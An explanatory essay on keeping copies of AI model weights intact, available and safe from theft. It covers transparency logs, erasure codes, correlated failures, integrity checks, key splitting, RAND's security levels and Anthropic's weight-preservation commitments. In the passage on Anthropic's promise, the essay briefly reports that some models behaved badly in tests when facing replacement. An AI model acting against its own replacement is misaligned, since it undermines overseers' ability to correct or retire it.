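Anyone can use a published hash of a model's weights to confirm that a leaked copy is genuine, so developers of secret models can instead publish a hash of the weights combined with a random 32-byte value. They then have to keep that value as carefully as their copy of the weights, because nobody can check the weights against the published hash without it.

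### The log behind Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. When it announced the system in June 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and to list each build in an "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device sends data only to a server that can attest that its software is on the public list.

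The log can expose a build made to target one user, which attestation alone cannot do. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that an attacker be unable to target a particular user's data. With an ordinary signature check, Apple, or someone who had stolen its key, could sign a special build that copied one person's requests. That person's phone would accept it, and nobody else would see it. If the phone requires a log entry, the special build has to appear on a list that researchers are reading. Apple has also released tools that let outsiders study the system and verify its security features, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

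According to the flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, Apple has since moved its most capable model to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. It argues that Apple's promise now depends on hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google, while Apple keeps the signing key and the log. The post also criticizes Apple because outsiders cannot reproduce the build, so they can't confirm that the servers run the published source code. That is a fair objection to relying on the source code, but researchers can still examine the published images. This takes longer than reading source code, and they may miss more.

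### Replicas and erasure codes

The simplest way to protect a reference copy is to keep several full replicas. Three replicas of a 1 TB model take up 3 TB, and the owner can lose any two replicas and still have the reference.

*Erasure coding* gives similar protection with less storage. The smallest example splits a file into two halves and stores their exclusive-or as a third piece. If the halves are 1011 and 0110, the third piece is 1101. An owner who loses the first half can combine 0110 with 1101 to recover 1011. The three pieces together take up one and a half times the size of the file, and any two are enough to rebuild it.

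Larger codes use the fact that ten points determine a polynomial of degree nine, just as two points determine a straight line. The program treats ten numbers from the file as points on such a curve and calculates four more. It repeats this for the whole file and stores each of the 14 sets of points in a different place. Any ten sets are enough to recover the curves and therefore the missing points. A 1 TB model becomes 14 pieces of 100 GB each.

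| | Three replicas | 10-of-14 code |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a 1 TB model | 3 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Losses it survives | Any two replicas | Any four pieces |
| Chance of losing the model in a year, if each replica or piece has an independent 1 per cent chance of loss and nobody repairs anything | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 5 million |
| Data to read when replacing one loss | 1 TB, to restore 1 TB | 1 TB, to restore 100 GB |
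| Sites needed to survive the loss of any one | Two | Four |

With the scheme in the last row, an owner who spreads the 14 pieces over three sites has to put at least five at one of them, and a fire there destroys the model even if the other two sites are undamaged.

Each piece needs its own reference hash. A 10-of-14 code can replace four bad pieces if the owner knows which ones are bad, but only two if the decoder also has to locate them. Checking every piece against its reference hash before decoding therefore doubles the number of bad pieces the code can replace.

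Erasure coding suits large collections, where halving the storage saves a lot of money. For a single model, a replica is often better because anyone can use it without decoding software, which may be hard to find in twenty years.

### Copies that fail together

The odds in the table assume that losses are independent. If each of three replicas has a 1 per cent chance of loss in a year, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a single event that would destroy all three also has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in a year, the total rises to about 0.1001 per cent, or one in a thousand. Adding a fourth replica exposed to the same event would barely reduce this risk, but moving one of the three out of its reach would reduce it greatly.

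Four shared causes are common:

| Shared cause | How it destroys every copy | How to separate the copies |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The provider closes it, or an intruder takes it over | Keep one copy with another company, under another login |
| One site | Fire, flood or seizure of the equipment | Keep one copy in another city |
| One administrator | Malice, or one mistyped command | Give a second person sole control of one copy |
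| One software fault | A program deletes data it wrongly thinks is unused, or copies damage from one replica to the rest | Keep one copy offline, or on a different storage system |

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, had copies of its systems in two regions of Google's cloud. In May 2024 Google's systems deleted both because of a mistake Google had made when setting up the fund's service. Both copies belonged to one account, so the separate regions protected UniSuper against a fire but not against this deletion. UniSuper also had backups with another provider, which helped it recover, according to a joint statement by the two organisations.

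Asking whether any one person, password or program could destroy every copy is more useful than counting the copies, which owners tend to do because it is easy.

### Rehashing, repair and restoration drills

A disk can return wrong data without reporting an error. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram et al., 2008) covers 1.53 million disks in working storage systems over 41 months. The systems stored a checksum with each block and recorded more than 400,000 mismatches. Cheaper disks had mismatches about ten times as often as expensive ones, but fewer than 1% of the cheaper disks were affected.

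The mismatches clustered within disks, and a disk was more likely to have them if another disk in the same system did. About 8 per cent were found only while a system was rebuilding a failed disk, when it may have had no other good copy. The study is old and disks have grown much larger since, so it is a better guide to the pattern of damage than to today's rates.

An owner can find silent damage by rehashing every copy on a schedule and comparing the results with the reference values. An owner who keeps three independent copies, checks them monthly and repairs any damage at once loses the model only if all three fail in the same month. This reduces the yearly chance of loss from one in a million to one in 144 million. Monthly checks don't protect against a shared cause such as a fire, so an owner who already does them should spend any further money on separating the copies.

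Repair needs some care about the order of steps:

1. Hash the copy that is to supply the data, and confirm that it matches the reference value.
2. Copy it to a new location, leaving the damaged file where it is.
3. Hash the new file.
4. Find out why the old one failed, and only then delete it.

Without a reference value, an owner with two differing copies cannot tell which is right. A program that automatically makes all copies identical may then overwrite the good copy with the bad one.

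A copy can also match its reference value and still be useless if nobody can find the decryption key or the software that runs the model. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database by mistake. By its account, the company then discovered that its regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and that the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier.

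A restoration drill finds such problems in advance. Someone who did not set up the backup restores a randomly chosen model on a machine with no access to the original, hashes it, loads it and runs it on a fixed set of questions. They should also record how long this takes, because a developer whose agreement allows three days to answer a challenge needs to know if restoring one checkpoint takes a week.

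### Copies that audit one another

LOCKSS, short for "lots of copies keep stuff safe", is a system from Stanford University's libraries for preserving online journals. Each participating library keeps its own copy, and the libraries' computers regularly check one another by voting. Maniatis and colleagues described the method in 2003, in *Preserving Peer Replicas by Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*.

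1. One library's computer invites a random sample of the others to vote on a journal, and sends each a fresh random value.
2. Each voter hashes the random value together with its own copy and returns the digest.
3. The first computer calculates what the digests should be, using its own copy.
4. If a large majority agrees, the copy is sound. If a large majority disagrees, the computer fetches a repair from one of the others and counts again.
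5. If the vote is anywhere in between, it calls for a human, because an even split suggests an attack and not ordinary damage.

The computers limit voting to a slow rate, so an attacker who has corrupted some copies can't speed it up to spread the damage. This gives the librarians time to respond.

LOCKSS does not need a trusted list of digests, so it can help when everyone has lost the reference value but many people still have the file. For example, twenty universities could use it to preserve the weights of an openly published model. The vote would not detect an alteration made before any of them downloaded the file, a limit shared by every method that only compares copies.

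The random value in step 1 is useful even to an owner who has the reference value. A storage company that has lost a model could still pass an ordinary check by returning a digest it had saved. It cannot pass a check that includes a new random value unless it still has the model's bytes. The owner needs a copy of the model to work out the right answer, or can prepare a few hundred random values and their answers before handing the file over.

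An auditor who has only a Merkle root can ask for randomly chosen blocks and the digests that link them to the root. For the 140 GB model with 8,192-byte blocks, 300 blocks and their digests total 2.7 MB. As with the traffic checks, a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent loss. It would almost certainly miss a single lost block, so the company still has to rehash the whole file itself.

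### Copies of secret weights

Everything so far favours more copies, but each copy of secret weights is also another thing to steal. The best-known advice on preventing such theft comes from the research institute RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels, from protection against amateurs (level 1) to protection against the most capable states (level 5). From level 2, RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, which it calls a prerequisite for many other protections. It warns that thieves can still get the weights from an extra, less secure copy even if the rest of the security is comprehensive.

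RAND's study does not say how many copies of the weights an owner should keep, because it covers only theft, copying and imitation. It mentions that the model's integrity and availability are important but does not cover them. A security team that followed only this study could end up with one well-protected copy and no backup.

That would be a mistake for an expensive model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A developer who lost the only copy would have to pay to train the model again, and the new version would differ slightly and match none of the old reference values.

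An example with invented numbers helps to show when to stop adding copies. In it, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of loss in a year, a shared cause adds a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all the copies at once, and thieves have a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the weights from each site.

| Copies | Chance of losing the model | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 2 | 0.11 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
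| 3 | 0.1001 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The second copy cuts the risk of loss by about a percentage point and adds a tenth of a point to the risk of theft. The third adds the same theft risk but cuts the risk of loss by only about a hundredth of a point. For a dangerous model, theft may be much worse than loss, since nobody can recall stolen weights. An owner with these odds should probably keep two copies, or three if the model is less dangerous, and spend the remaining money on separating them. A backup on a disconnected disk in a vault is harder to steal from than the servers that handle customer requests, so it adds less theft risk than the table assumes.

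Developers take the risk of theft seriously. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

### Encrypted copies and divided keys

Encryption lets the owner keep more copies in less secure places, because a thief who takes one can't read it without the key. But the owner still has to protect the key, which is only 32 bytes, from theft and loss.

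An owner can divide the key so that no single person holds it. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the owner hides the key as a point on a curve and gives each holder a different point. In a simplified version, the key is 7, and the owner picks 5 at random to make the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. Three holders receive the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where *y* is 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key at *x* = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can reach any value at *x* = 0. (Real systems use a different arithmetic, in which this holds exactly.) The method is mathematically similar to erasure coding, but a piece of an erasure-coded file usually reveals part of the contents.

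Suppose five people hold shares of the key, any three shares can restore it, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of losing their share over ten years, which is not long for a reference. The chance that at least three people lose their shares is about 0.9 per cent. If that happens, all the encrypted copies become useless at once, however many there are and wherever they are stored, because the owner made them all depend on the same key.

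Regular checks greatly reduce this risk. The owner can record a digest of each share, and each holder can confirm once a year that their share still matches its digest, without showing the share to anyone. The shares are random and 32 bytes long, so their digests reveal nothing useful. If a share is missing, three of the remaining holders can restore the key and issue a new set.

Custodians of encrypted copies need a reference value too. The owner should record one digest for the encrypted file, which a custodian can check without the key, and another for the weights inside. If the owner encrypts the model again with a new key, only the first digest changes. The new key protects future copies but not one that a thief already has, since the old key still opens that copy.

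At level 5, RAND calls for a policy of irrecoverable keys, with no alternative access and no system for retrieving a lost key, and puts security well ahead of availability. Keeping shares as a spare for a key in daily use would seem to break this rule, but a key that existed only as shares and opened only the archive copy arguably would not. RAND did not think anyone could achieve level 5 in 2024, so for most developers the question has been theoretical. An owner who adopts such a policy should accept that the model can't be recovered if the key is lost.

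### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Companies often stop offering old models, and outsiders then can't tell whether the weights still exist. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave four reasons: some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, the models might have interests of their own.

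Anthropic called preserving model weights a small and low-cost step, and the storage itself would cost little. Its *Model deprecations* lists 20 model versions retired by early December 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, but if each took up 2 TB, one copy of all of them would fit on two 28 TB disks costing about €1,000. Keeping a model available to customers costs far more because it ties up accelerators, and Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Within preservation, guarding secret weights for decades costs more than storing them.

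The promise was still in place in December 2026. The main addition to it concerns Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still reach the model and that others can request access for their own programs. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, and requests to most retired models fail.

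Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights but objected that it lasts only as long as the company. He suggested having someone else take over the weights if Anthropic closes, until they are safe to release. This is a good suggestion, because bankruptcy could affect every backup the company holds. However, Anthropic would have to choose a custodian now, while it can still pay for one, and trust that custodian with its secrets.

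Outsiders also cannot check the promise. Anthropic did not say how many copies it keeps or publish any digests of them. It could put a digest of each retired model in a public log, optionally mixed with a random value to prevent people from confirming leaks. An auditor could then confirm that a model brought back ten years later had its original weights.

### Replacing an ageing hash function

A well-kept copy may still be usable after the hash function that identifies it is no longer secure. The owner then needs to create a new reference hash and link it to the old one, so that others have a reason to trust it. This requires reading the data once.

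1. Read the reference copy and compute the old and new digests in the same pass, for instance SHA-256 and SHA3-256.
2. Compare the SHA-256 digest with the old reference value. If they differ, stop and find out why, because a new digest would make a damaged or altered file look approved.
3. Write a record that contains both digests, the old signature and the date, then sign it.
4. Publish the record in a log and send it to everyone who has the old value.

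One machine reading 2 GB per second would take 174 days to rehash the 30 petabytes that the Hugging Face Hub held in 2024, and a hundred such machines would take less than two days.

An owner should do this while people still trust the old function. A SHA-256 value recorded in 2026 for an honest file would still be useful after someone found a collision, but the owner would have to prove that the value dated from 2026. Someone who made a colliding pair in 2036 could sign one of the files and write 2026 on it.

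A *timestamp* supplies that proof. It is a signed statement from an independent service that a digest existed at a certain time. Timestamps also become less reliable with age, because they rely on signatures and hash functions of their own. IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* therefore has the owner obtain a new timestamp, covering the data and all the earlier timestamps, before the old mechanism fails. Each timestamp in the resulting chain was made while its method was still sound.

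The full standard is from Gondrom (2007), in *RFC 4998*. It lets an owner put the digests of many files into one hash tree and request a timestamp for the root alone, so an archive of a million firmware images needs only one. An early draft by Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, already distinguished two kinds of renewal:

| What is ageing | Renewal | What the owner needs |
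|---|---|---|
| The timestamp's signature or certificate | Hash the old timestamp and obtain a new one for it | Only the old timestamp |
| The hash function that identifies the files | Hash the files again with a new function, together with the old timestamps | Every file |

*Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, a manual page for the free cryptography library Bouncy Castle, lists functions for both, so programmers do not have to write their own. Signatures may need renewing first, because quantum computers threaten them more than hashes. Renewing a timestamp involves so little data that an owner could do it every few years, without waiting for someone to report a weakness.

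Replacing a hash function is harder when digests are also addresses. Each Git commit's digest covers the commit before it, so a new function changes every digest in a project's history. Git's developers released experimental support for SHA-256 in October 2020, more than three years after the first SHA-1 collision. Each repository had to use one function throughout, and early versions could not exchange commits between SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories. The developers' plan includes a table that translates old digests into new ones, so that a SHA-1 digest in an old email or contract still leads to the right commit. They chose version 3.0 to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories, but existing ones stay on SHA-1 until someone converts them.

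A company that has pinned a model to a commit on the Hub will need a table matching old commit hashes to new ones if the repository ever moves to a new hash function. The pointer files for the weights already use SHA-256, so if the company also recorded the weights' digests, it can keep using them.
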